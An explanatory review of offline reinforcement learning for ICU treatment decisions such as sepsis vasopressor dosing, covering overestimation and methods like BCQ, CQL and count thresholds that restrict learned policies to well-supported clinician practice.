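# Safety constraints and multi-objective methods in clinical reinforcement learning

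## Learning treatment rules from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its choices to increase its total score over time. In games and robotics it learns by trial and error. Researchers mostly can't do this in medicine, because trying unproven doses on patients exposes them to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial. Instead, they use offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of records of treatments that doctors have already given. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind. Three had tested their results in a trial with people and two in a simulator.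 The other 45 relied on historical records alone.

### A decision about blood pressure

When a patient in intensive care has low blood pressure, clinicians must decide whether to give a vasopressor, a drug that constricts the blood vessels. It can raise blood pressure within minutes, but it can also deprive organs of blood, disturb the heart's rhythm and raise blood sugar.

Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, reduce the vasopressor decision to a single half-hour. It begins at about the time when mean arterial pressure, an average over the heartbeat, first falls below 60 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Fifteen minutes later, they summarise the patient in nine measurements, which make up the *state*: blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate, a coma score, creatinine, inspired oxygen, bilirubin and platelet count. The *action*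 is whether the patient receives a vasopressor over the next fifteen minutes. Most patients are already on one by then, so the practical question is often whether to continue. The *reward*, the number the algorithm tries to make large, is the blood pressure at minute thirty.

One patient in the data started with a blood pressure of 58 and received a vasopressor within minutes. The pressure still fell to 48 at minute 15. The doctors continued the infusion, and the pressure was 53 at minute 30. The state therefore includes the pressure of 48, the action is "give", and the reward is 53. These values don't show what the pressure would have been without the drug.

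A *policy* is a rule that maps a patient's state to a treatment, or to a probability for each treatment. Weisenthal and colleagues use the logistic form

$$\pi_\beta(\text{give}\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta^\top s}}{1+e^{\beta^\top s}},$$

where $s$ is the list of nine measurements and $\beta$ holds one weight for each. A negative weight on blood pressure means that the drug becomes more likely as the pressure gets lower. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward that patients would receive if doctors followed it, which in this case is simply the average final blood pressure. Two policies matter throughout. The *clinician policy* consists of the treatment probabilities that doctors actually followed when the records were made (papers call it the behaviour policy), and the *learned policy* is the new one that the algorithm proposes.

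### MIMIC and the sepsis dosing problem

The roughly 4,700 blood-pressure patients come from MIMIC-III. MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a family of databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version, *MIMIC-IV*, covers 94,458 intensive-care stays of 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). Its makers removed names and shifted dates but deliberately left the data uncleaned, so implausible values remain. Any researcher who completes the required training and signs a data use agreement can work with it, which largely explains why it is used so often.

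Sepsis dosing is a recurring task on MIMIC. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional treatment, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give intravenous fluid until it stops helping, and then add vasopressors. Hospital mortality exceeds 40% once fluids alone no longer maintain the pressure, and specialists still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. Doctors face this choice repeatedly over several days, unlike in the half-hour case above.

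Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) set the pattern with the "AI Clinician", described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III into four-hour steps and grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. On a second database of 79,073 admissions, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' policy. The learned policy would have put patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

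The study did not treat any patients with that policy. Both figures come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from records produced under another. Komorowski and colleagues also found the lowest mortality among patients whose actual doses matched the algorithm's suggestions, but the same pattern would appear if doctors and the algorithm tended to agree on easier cases. The study's grid of 25 doses is still in use. *medR* (2026) applies it to 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) has a language model propose candidate doses from a grid of the same size.

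Researchers also still use four-hour steps, which can distort the order of events. When Frost and colleagues grouped insulin records from MIMIC-IV into fixed intervals, the grouping reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of the glucose readings and insulin changes that fell within the same interval, so a high reading that had prompted a dose looked like a result of that dose.

### Judging a dose by what follows

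When treatment decisions are repeated, a dose that looks good now may leave the patient worse off later. The *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, accounts for this by estimating the total future reward from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. A clinician who knew the Q-function of the best policy could treat well by always choosing the treatment with the highest Q in the patient's current state.

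Q-learning builds up such an estimate one recorded step at a time. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the update as

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\Big(r_t+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s_{t+1},a)-Q(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at this step and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each record moves the estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less (the AI Clinician used 0.99). Suppose the current estimate for a dose is 20, the step brings no immediate reward, and the best treatment in the next state has an estimate of 40. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 20 towards 39.6, to 21.96.

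Q-learning finds the optimal treatment rule if every combination of state and treatment appears in the data infinitely often. Hospital records fall far short of this. The combinations that occur often enough to be evaluated are the *support* of the data, and identifying them requires knowing which treatments clinicians tend to choose in each state.

### Estimating the clinician policy

A record contains the treatment that a patient received but not the probability that the same doctor would have chosen differently on another day, so researchers have to estimate that probability.

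Logistic regression, the simplest method, fits one weight per measurement to make the recorded decisions as likely as possible. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar other patients for each patient and counts the treatments they received. *POPCORN* (2020) used the 100 nearest neighbours, with a similarity measure built by hand with an intensive-care doctor. Occasionally none of the 100 had received the treatment that the patient actually got. *POPCORN* then set that treatment's probability to 3%, because a probability of zero would mean it could not have happened. A neural network can fit more complicated treatment habits than either method, but its estimates may be overconfident.

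The model's estimated probabilities need to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of receiving a vasopressor should have received one. A calibration curve plots the observed share against the estimated probability for patients not used to fit the model, and a well-calibrated model's curve stays near the diagonal. Weisenthal and colleagues note that an S-shaped curve suggests the model is too simple, while a mirrored S suggests it has fitted noise. The curve for their own logistic model stayed close to the diagonal.

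Sepsis dosing is harder, with 25 treatments instead of two. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) measured how far each method's probabilities were from a reference, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They grouped patients by SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. Among the least ill, with scores up to 4, nearest neighbours missed the reference by 0.13, while logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) missed it by between 0.21 and 0.25. The gap between nearest neighbours and the other methods was wider among the sickest patients, with scores of 14 and above. There, nearest neighbours missed by 0.20, the random forest by 0.34, logistic regression by 0.36 and the neural network by 0.43. The neural network therefore did worst on the group with the fewest records. The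 comparison somewhat favours nearest neighbours, because the reference was itself a nearest-neighbour count on held-out patients. But when Raghu and colleagues used two of the models to estimate the value of a policy whose results they could check, nearest neighbours again had the smaller error with an estimator that relied only on these probabilities (2.48 against 4.04 on a random split of the patients). The difference disappeared with an estimator that relied on a separate model of outcomes. In a toy navigation problem, probabilities that were off by only 0.06 on average could make the estimated value wrong by more than 50%.

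Even a perfectly calibrated clinician policy is of no use for evaluating a treatment that clinicians never gave. If doctors always give a vasopressor when blood pressure drops to 40, there are no untreated patients at 40 to compare with, and any claim about them is a guess based on patients who were less ill. Offline learning therefore requires what statisticians call *positivity*, meaning that each treatment under consideration had some chance of being given in every state. This depends on doctors treating similar patients differently. Where they all agree, it is impossible to tell from the records whether they are right.

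### Why the highest estimate misleads

Positivity requires only that the chance of clinicians giving a treatment be above zero. A treatment they rarely gave meets this requirement but is still hard to evaluate reliably.

Suppose that 400 similar patients received a low dose of vasopressor, 100 a medium dose and 4 a high dose. Suppose also that the dose has no effect, so final blood pressure has a true mean of 60 mmHg at all three doses, with a standard deviation of 12 mmHg. The average of $n$ patients then typically differs from the true mean by about $12/\sqrt{n}$ mmHg, which is 0.6 for the low dose, 1.2 for the medium dose and 6 for the high dose.

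Suppose the four high-dose patients happen to do well and average 66, while the other two doses average 60.4 and 59.5. Taking the maximum selects the high dose, at 66. If the four instead do badly and average 54, the maximum is 60.4, from one of the other doses. Taking the maximum therefore favors estimates that are high by chance. Over many repetitions with normally distributed errors, it selects the high dose 46% of the time, the medium dose 28% and the low dose 26%. The selected estimate averages 62.7, although no dose delivers more than 60. Even if the high dose were truly 3 mmHg worse than the others, it would still be selected more than a quarter of the time.

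None of the three estimates is biased on its own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that errors that average out to zero can still push the highest estimate above the true value, and shows that this effect grows with the number of actions, of which sepsis dosing has 25. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the errors may vary far more for actions that are poorly represented in the data, which is why the high dose above is the most likely to have the highest estimate.

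In a sequence of decisions, overestimates spread. The Q-learning update takes a maximum over the treatments in the *next* state, so an inflated estimate there raises the estimate for whatever treatment led to it, and so on backwards through the patient's stay. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this mechanism and calls the maximum dangerous offline. An offline algorithm gets no new results to correct its estimates, whereas one that could experiment would, as *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out, try the overrated action, observe the poor result and correct itself.

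Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this in the AI Clinician by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times. In the example above, a cutoff of five patients would exclude the high dose, but one more patient would be enough to include it, with a typical error of 5.4 instead of 6. Later methods go further. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the estimates for treatments that are poorly supported by the data.

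### Three sources of danger

Poor support is a shortage of data, so more records would in principle fix it, as long as doctors sometimes gave the treatment in question. Two other dangers would remain no matter how many records there were.

The reward used to learn a treatment rule can omit harms. If the reward is blood pressure at minute thirty, a drug that raises the pressure counts as a success even when it cuts off the blood supply to the gut. Weisenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may be too simple because it leaves out death and lasting illness. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that sepsis is the natural end of life for some frail patients, and that having survival as the only goal also leaves out comfort and dignity.

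A badly chosen reward and thin data can also combine to produce bad recommendations. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis policy whose reward penalised high SOFA scores. It recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, these patients had received aggressive treatment but still had poor rewards because they were so ill. The records contained no untreated patients of the same severity, so the algorithm could not learn that leaving them untreated was worse.

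The other is *unmeasured confounding*, distortion by facts that influenced both the treatment and the outcome but are missing from the records. Doctors often stop vasopressors because the patient is dying and the family has chosen comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the historical data don't label these withdrawals, so they look like any other decision to reduce the dose. Komorowski and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 by excluding patients who had been on vasopressors, came off them by the end of the data collection and died within 24 hours. This proxy is sensible, but it misses patients who took longer to die. In the blood-pressure case, the cause of the low pressure is also a confounder. Doctors may know whether it is sepsis or bleeding, and the two may respond differently to the drug,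 but none of the nine measurements identifies the cause.

Limiting how far the learned policy may depart from the clinician policy addresses poor support by keeping the algorithm to treatments that enough patients have received. It also gives some indirect protection against harms omitted from the reward. Weisenthal and colleagues argue that doctors already weigh death and illness when they choose treatments, so a policy that stays close to theirs reflects some of that judgement. The protection therefore depends on how well the doctors weighed those outcomes.

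When a reward leaves out harm, the most direct fix is to add a separate harm term to the objective, provided the harm was recorded. This does not fix poor support, where few patients in the records received a given treatment. The estimated harm of a rarely used dose is as noisy as its estimated benefit, so an algorithm that searches for low harm will tend to favor doses that look safe because the few patients who received them were lucky.

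Neither limiting a policy's departure from existing practice nor adding a harm term removes unmeasured confounding. The limit does cap its effect. If the learned policy may change the probability of treatment by at most five percentage points, a wrong belief about the drug changes the treatment of at most five patients in a hundred. A harm term can introduce the same error, because sicker patients get more vasopressors and also have more complications. Unless the records capture how sick they were, the complications are wrongly attributed to the drug. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the fact that confounded records can only bound a policy's value, and the bounds depend on the assumed strength of the hidden influence. Weisenthal and colleagues advise collecting data on a suspected confounder if at all possible.

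## Restricting the policy to treatments clinicians have used

The most direct protection against an overestimated treatment is to stop the algorithm from choosing it. Several methods do this by comparing each treatment with what clinicians gave to similar patients. Some forbid rare treatments, while others lower their estimated value or leave the decision to clinicians. Computer scientists developed most of these methods between 2017 and 2021 on video games, simulated robots and small mazes, and medical researchers later adopted them.

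### Dropping rare treatments

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) forbids treatments that clinicians seldom choose. The original version, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), handled continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint. It drew several candidate actions from a model trained on the recorded actions and chose the one with the highest Q-value. Clinical studies usually work with a short list of treatments, so they can use a simpler version that Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and tested on Atari games.

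This discrete BCQ first estimates the clinician policy, written $G(a\mid s)$. In each state it divides every treatment's probability by that of the commonest treatment and discards those whose ratio does not exceed a threshold $\tau$. It then takes the highest Q-value among the rest:

$$\pi(s)=\underset{a:\;G(a\mid s)/\max_{a'}G(a'\mid s)\,>\,\tau}{\arg\max}\;Q(s,a).$$

Suppose four treatments are available in some state:

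| Treatment | Clinician probability | Ratio to the commonest | Q-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 45 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 | 50 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.03 | 90 |

With no limit, the policy picks D. A threshold of 0.1 removes D, so the policy picks C. A threshold of 0.3 also removes C, so the policy picks B. A threshold of 0.5 leaves only A, so the policy copies the clinicians' usual choice.

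During learning, the limit also applies to the maximum in the Q-learning update. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.99, an update whose next state is the one in the table has a target of 89.1 without the limit and 49.5 with a threshold of 0.1. The limit therefore keeps an inflated estimate for D from spreading back to earlier decisions.

Some studies apply the cutoff to the probability itself. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) did this for 18,377 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. An absolute cutoff is stricter where doctors' choices are spread over many doses, because every dose then has a low probability. A cutoff on the ratio to the highest probability always allows at least the most common dose.

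Either way, the result depends on the estimate of the clinician policy. Sun and Tang trained one set of policies with nearest-neighbour estimates and another with neural-network estimates. Of the 32 value estimates they made for each set, 7 fell below the clinicians' value for the nearest-neighbour policies and 12 for the neural-network policies. The comparison probably favours nearest neighbours somewhat, because Sun and Tang also used nearest-neighbour estimates to evaluate both sets. Even with rare doses masked, the learned policies distributed their doses very differently from the clinicians, and Sun and Tang say this may limit the policies' clinical use.

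The older sampling approach is being used again with language models. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, a model trained to imitate clinicians proposes $N$ doses, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. With $N=1$ the policy simply imitates clinicians, and a larger $N$ lets it depart further from what they do. A treatment that clinicians choose with probability $p$ appears at least once among $N$ draws with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Treatment D would appear in 18% of samples of ten, and the policy would choose it whenever it appeared. Sampling therefore keeps the policy from using a rare treatment more than $N$ times as often as the imitation model does, but it does not rule the treatment out.

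### Lowering the estimates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every treatment available and changes the Q-values instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error of Q-learning. For one record in which the patient received treatment $a_{\text{rec}}$, the penalty is

$$\alpha\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})\right],$$

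where $\alpha$ sets its strength. Take three treatments with Q-values 1, 2 and 4. The exponentials add up to about 64.7, and the logarithm of that is 4.17. If the patient received the second treatment, the bracket is $4.17-2=2.17$. If the patient received the third, it is only 0.17. The penalty is therefore large when some other treatment has a much higher estimate than the one the doctor chose.

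Training reduces the penalty by changing the Q-values. The first term pushes each value down in proportion to its share of the 64.7, which is 4% for the first treatment, 11% for the second and 84% for the third. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that, in general, the largest Q-value dominates this term and takes most of the reduction. The second term pushes the recorded treatment's value up by a full unit. If doctors often give the third treatment, the two pushes on its value roughly cancel, but if they almost never give it, the value keeps falling until the ordinary Q-learning error offsets the downward push.

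Over many records, the pushes balance when each treatment's share of the exponentials equals the frequency with which clinicians gave it. The bracket is the same loss used to train a classifier to predict the clinicians' choices, so with a very large $\alpha$, CQL ranks treatments by how often clinicians gave them. How large $\alpha$ must be for this to happen depends on the scale of the rewards. For the four treatments in the BCQ example, the log-sum-exp is almost exactly 90, so a record of treatment A has a bracket of 50.

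Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's average estimated value will, with high probability, not exceed its true value. With more data, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough. The guarantee covers the average over the treatments the policy would choose. Individual estimates can still be too high, especially for common treatments, which the second term pushes up, so a clinician could not treat the CQL estimate for a particular dose as a lower bound on that dose's true value. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests policies on simulated patients, includes a "guarded" CQL because the standard one may still give high values to rare, weakly supported treatments. Another variant, pruned CQL, uses secondary outcomes to rule treatments out.

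*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids the problem of unseen treatments by never evaluating them. IQL replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with an *expectile* of the Q-values of recorded treatments. At level 0.5, the expectile is the ordinary mean. Higher levels give more weight to values above the expectile, and as the level approaches 1, it approaches the highest value among the treatments that clinicians used. For A to D, the expectile is 43.3 at level 0.5, 49.8 at level 0.9 and 74.2 at level 0.99. At moderate levels, the doubtful estimate of 90 has little influence because so few patients received D, but at very high levels it largely determines the result.

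IQL then trains a policy to imitate the recorded decisions, giving more weight to those whose Q-value exceeds the expectile $V$. The weight is $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$, so if $\beta$ is zero, every decision counts equally and the result is ordinary imitation.

### Counting cases and marking unknown territory

BCQ's ratio does not account for how many patients it is based on. If six of the ten patients in a state received treatment A, three received B and one received C, then C has a ratio of 1/6 (about 0.17) and passes a threshold of 0.1 based on one patient. Requiring a minimum number of patients per treatment would exclude C.

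*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) sets a minimum count $N_\wedge$ for each combination of state and treatment. For combinations below the minimum, the policy keeps the clinicians' probability. It gives the remaining probability to the well-supported treatment with the highest Q-value. Suppose 200 patients were in the state from the BCQ example, so that 120 received A, 60 B, 16 C and 4 D. With a minimum of 5, the policy gives D to 2% of patients, as the clinicians did, and C to the other 98%. With a minimum of 20, C and D keep their 8% and 2%, and B gets 90%. The policy keeps doctors' rare choices at their old frequency, whereas BCQ removes them. A looser variant lets the policy use poorly supported treatments less often than the clinicians did. Laroche and colleagues found this variant safer than the original in their experiments,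 although it lacks the original's mathematical guarantee.

That guarantee says that with high probability the new policy will be at most slightly worse than the old one. It needs far more data than hospitals have. Laroche and colleagues start from a formula for the count at which unrestricted learning would be safe:

$$N_\wedge=8\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\zeta}\right)^{2}\left[m\ln 2+\ln\frac{2mk}{\delta}\right].$$

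Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $\zeta$ is the acceptable loss, $\delta$ is the chance of a larger loss, and $m$ and $k$ are the numbers of states and treatments. With 100 states, three treatments, a discount factor of 0.99, a 5% chance of a larger loss and an acceptable loss of a tenth of $V_{\max}$, the formula requires about 630 million cases of each combination of state and treatment. The guarantee for the restricted policy comes from a bound of the same form. The guarantee also assumes that the clinician policy is known exactly, as *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) points out, but that policy can only be estimated from medical records. In practice, a count threshold is a sensible rule of thumb.

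A pessimistic decision process also considers where a treatment leads. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, first learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They mark each combination of state and action as known if they can vouch for the model's accuracy there, and as unknown otherwise. Any unknown combination leads to an artificial final state, HALT, with a large negative reward. If the reward for death is −100, for example, the penalty could be set so that entering an unknown combination counts as badly as dying. A policy's value in this altered model is approximately a lower bound on its real value. The algorithm can depart freely from the clinicians' choices within the known combinations, but the penalty discourages even a familiar treatment if it tends to bring patients into conditions that the records hardly cover.

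These rules are meant to find a good policy among those the data support, not the best possible treatment. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), which sets its cutoff on the estimated frequency of each combination of patient state and treatment, defines its goal as a policy close to the best one with sufficient support in the data.

### Children on life support

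Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Few children need it, and researchers cannot try new settings on them. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 78 children, averaging 80 hours each. Every hour, the policy decides whether to raise, lower or maintain each of four settings: the machine's blood flow, oxygen flow and oxygen fraction, and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. The reward combines changes in physiological stability with a score for neurological injury.

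The researchers learned a separate policy for each setting, so they judged three options at a time instead of 81 combinations. They grouped the children's hourly conditions into 100 clusters and applied the count rule of Laroche and colleagues within each cluster, with minimum counts of 5, 10 and 15. They compared this with unconstrained learning and with a model that only imitated clinicians. They estimated each policy's value by fitting another Q-function for it and averaging the predictions over the starting conditions of children whose data they had held out. Disagreement is the share of hours in which the policy's preferred action differed from the recorded one.

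| Policy | Estimated value (higher is better) | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learning | −0.18 | 0.68 |
| Count threshold 5 | −3.04 | 0.20 |
| Count threshold 10 | −3.56 | 0.11 |
| Count threshold 15 | −3.56 | 0.09 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 5, the constraint removes most of the estimated gain from unconstrained learning. But the unconstrained policy disagrees with clinicians in two hours out of three, and the Q-function used to evaluate it was trained on few cases like those the policy creates. Its estimated −0.18 may therefore be largely the kind of overestimate that the constraint is meant to prevent, and the study doesn't show how much of the gain was real.

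The improvement of 1.28 over imitation is also hard to interpret. Where data are sparse, the constrained policy uses the clinicians' frequencies in each cluster, while the imitation policy in the table comes from a different and more elaborate model. The published comparison doesn't include the value of the cluster frequencies alone, so some of the 1.28 could come from using them instead of that model. This might help explain why the policy with a threshold of 15 has almost the same disagreement as imitation but an estimated value 0.76 higher.

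Low disagreement is a weak sign of safety because clinicians left the settings unchanged in most hours. A policy that never changed anything would agree with them most of the time and could still miss every change a patient needed. The thresholds count hours, so 15 cases may all come from the same child. Even so, a minimum of 15 excludes many of the rarer adjustments, because about 4,200 training hours are divided into 100 clusters, an average of only 42 hours each. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues call for validation at several centres and direct evaluation by clinicians before any clinical use.

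### Diuretics for patients short of breath

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of a simpler decision. Once a day, for up to eight days, the policy decides whether to give a loop diuretic. These drugs remove excess fluid through the kidneys, and doctors differ widely on when to start and stop them. The study used 36,570 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital, all of adults who needed extra oxygen on their first day. The reward is +100 if the patient leaves the hospital alive or is still alive on day eight, and −100 if the patient dies.

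Lee and colleagues grouped patients into 60 states and combined BCQ with a pessimistic decision process. As a third restriction, the policy deferred to clinicians where the choice seemed to make little difference to the outcome. This happened in 36 states. In 22 others, the policy recommended what most clinicians already did, and it went against the majority in only two. In those two states, it always recommended a diuretic, which clinicians had given in 34% and 35% of cases. Diuretics were therefore about half as common as the alternative, so the data still included many patients who had received them.

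Following the majority can still change a patient's treatment. In the 24 states where the policy made a recommendation, that recommendation differed from the treatment the patient received on 17.7% of patient-days. About half of these differences arose in the two disputed states, and the rest arose where the policy matched the majority's choice but the patient's own doctor had chosen differently.

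On the 6,805 hospitalizations from 2019 that Lee and colleagues had held out, the policy lowered estimated mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%. The evidence is borderline. A one-sided test gave a P value of .03, but the 95% interval for the reduction, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, just includes zero. The result is clearer among the 2,152 hospitalizations that passed through one of the two disputed states, where estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 points.

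The patients in the disputed states were somewhat older than average and had mild kidney impairment. Lee and colleagues suggest that this made doctors hesitant to give diuretics, and that the patients might have benefited from them anyway because blood tests pointed to fluid overload. That is plausible, but doctors may have given diuretics to the patients who looked most likely to respond, for reasons the records don't contain.

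The researchers also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Without the rule about deferring in unimportant states, they found no usable policy, because every candidate departed so far from practice that too few past patients were informative about it. BCQ and the pessimistic process were evidently not enough by themselves. When the researchers kept the deferral rule but used only one division of the data and one definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, compared with 6.2% for the clinicians.

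### Distance as a measure of support

Counting requires groups of patients who are similar enough to count together. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, avoids grouping by measuring how far each recorded combination of condition and treatment lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. The closest 30% of combinations receive no penalty. For the others, the method expresses the excess distance as a standardised score $U$ and subtracts

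$$\lambda\left(2-\frac{1.5}{1+U}\right)U$$

from the reward, where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. A score of 1 costs $1.25\lambda$ and a score of 3 costs about $4.9\lambda$. Ordinary IQL then learns from the reduced rewards. Because the records don't change, the computer can work out every penalty once before training starts.

Wanjari applied this to the 25-dose sepsis problem in MIMIC-III. Ordinary IQL matched the clinicians' dose 68.7% of the time, and Wanjari says it collapsed into imitation. Adding the distance penalty lowered overall agreement to 64.2% but raised agreement in the last few steps of each stay from 75.0% to 86.4%. On average, the Q-value of the policy's choice was 0.017 below that of the clinician's choice with ordinary IQL and 0.014 above it with the penalty, which Wanjari takes as a sign of active improvement.

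This evidence is weak because each method's policy was evaluated with its own Q-function, and the two Q-functions were trained on different rewards. A positive difference means that the policy's choices score higher under its own Q-function. Agreement at the end of a stay isn't clearly desirable either, since the final doses of patients who died include withdrawals of treatment.

Wanjari also computes the penalty only for recorded combinations of patient and treatment, so it never applies to a treatment that no doctor gave, although its purpose suggests that it should. It does apply to about 70% of the recorded combinations. A combination can be far from its neighbours because either the treatment or the patient was unusual, so a standard dose given to someone with a rare set of measurements may also receive a heavy penalty.

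### Common, rare and correct

All of these methods reasonably use frequency as a stand-in for reliability, but frequency is a poor guide to quality. If most doctors in a hospital give too little of a drug, the low dose has the most support in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the effect with two simulated robots that learned to move from a mixture of expert and random actions. CQL performed worse as the share of random actions grew. Part of the decline may be due to having fewer good examples, but CQL's penalty also doesn't distinguish common good actions from common bad ones.

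The opposite error is to exclude a rare treatment that is right. In the BCQ example, D's estimate of 90 could be luck, or D could be an excellent treatment that few doctors know about. More records would help to settle this. With 100,000 patients in the same state, about 2,000 would have received D, which is enough to judge it, but its ratio would still be 0.03, so BCQ with a threshold of 0.1 would still exclude it. A count threshold would keep it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if clinicians *never* give the best treatment in some state, no amount of data will lead BCQ to it.

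Doctors may also use a treatment rarely because few patients are ill enough to need it, as with high doses in sepsis. A partial remedy is to evaluate the components of a treatment separately. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) does this with BCQ for 19,287 sepsis patients, treating the value of a dose pair as the sum of a fluid part and a vasopressor part. The value of a rare pair can then be estimated from all patients who received either dose. This assumes that the two drugs' effects are additive, which may not hold in a patient whose blood pressure depends on both.

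Making the limit stricter reduces the risk from luck and increases the other two. At their strictest settings, all the methods here that limit the policy directly produce some form of imitation. This happens when BCQ's threshold is 1, when no combination reaches the count threshold, or when the policy takes a single draw from a model of the clinicians. Kullback-Leibler penalties, which increase with the policy's overall distance from the clinicians' probabilities, have the same effect at their strictest. Imitation can make care more consistent, but it can't reveal that the usual care is wrong.

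Researchers therefore have to choose how strict to make the limit, with little help from theory. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) tried BCQ thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on simulated sepsis patients and notes that a higher threshold leaves the algorithm less data to learn from. Researchers can run each resulting policy in a simulator to see how the patients fare, but with hospital records they have to choose using estimated values, which are least reliable for the policies that a loose limit allows.

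## Changing only a few parts of the clinicians' decision rule

Batch-constrained Q-learning and the count rules restrict treatments individually. A Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty leaves every treatment available but subtracts from the policy's value an amount that grows with the policy's overall distance from the clinicians' probabilities. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used this distance to train policies that control simulated robots and play Atari games from screen images. Their algorithm improves a policy in many steps and keeps each new policy close to the previous one, because it predicts the new policy's reward from situations that the previous policy reached. This prediction becomes less reliable the more the two policies differ.

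### A small distance that is hard to explain

Suppose clinicians give a drug to a certain kind of patient with probability $p$, and the learned policy gives it with probability $q$. The KL distance between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the probabilities are equal. For $p=0.3$ and $q=0.5$ it is $0.3\ln 0.6+0.7\ln 1.4=-0.1532+0.2355$, or about 0.082. Swapping the two policies gives 0.087, so it is not strictly a distance. The objective is the policy's value minus $\lambda$ times the average KL divergence over all patients, where $\lambda$ sets how strict the penalty is.

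Schulman and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty guarantees that no step makes the policy worse. The coefficient in their proof is $4\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single action can change the expected total reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, the coefficient is 39,600 times $\varepsilon$, which would allow only tiny steps. In practice they capped the average distance instead of using the penalty, which removes the guarantee. A hospital with a fixed set of records also has to choose the strictness once, because it can't collect new data after each step as a robot can.

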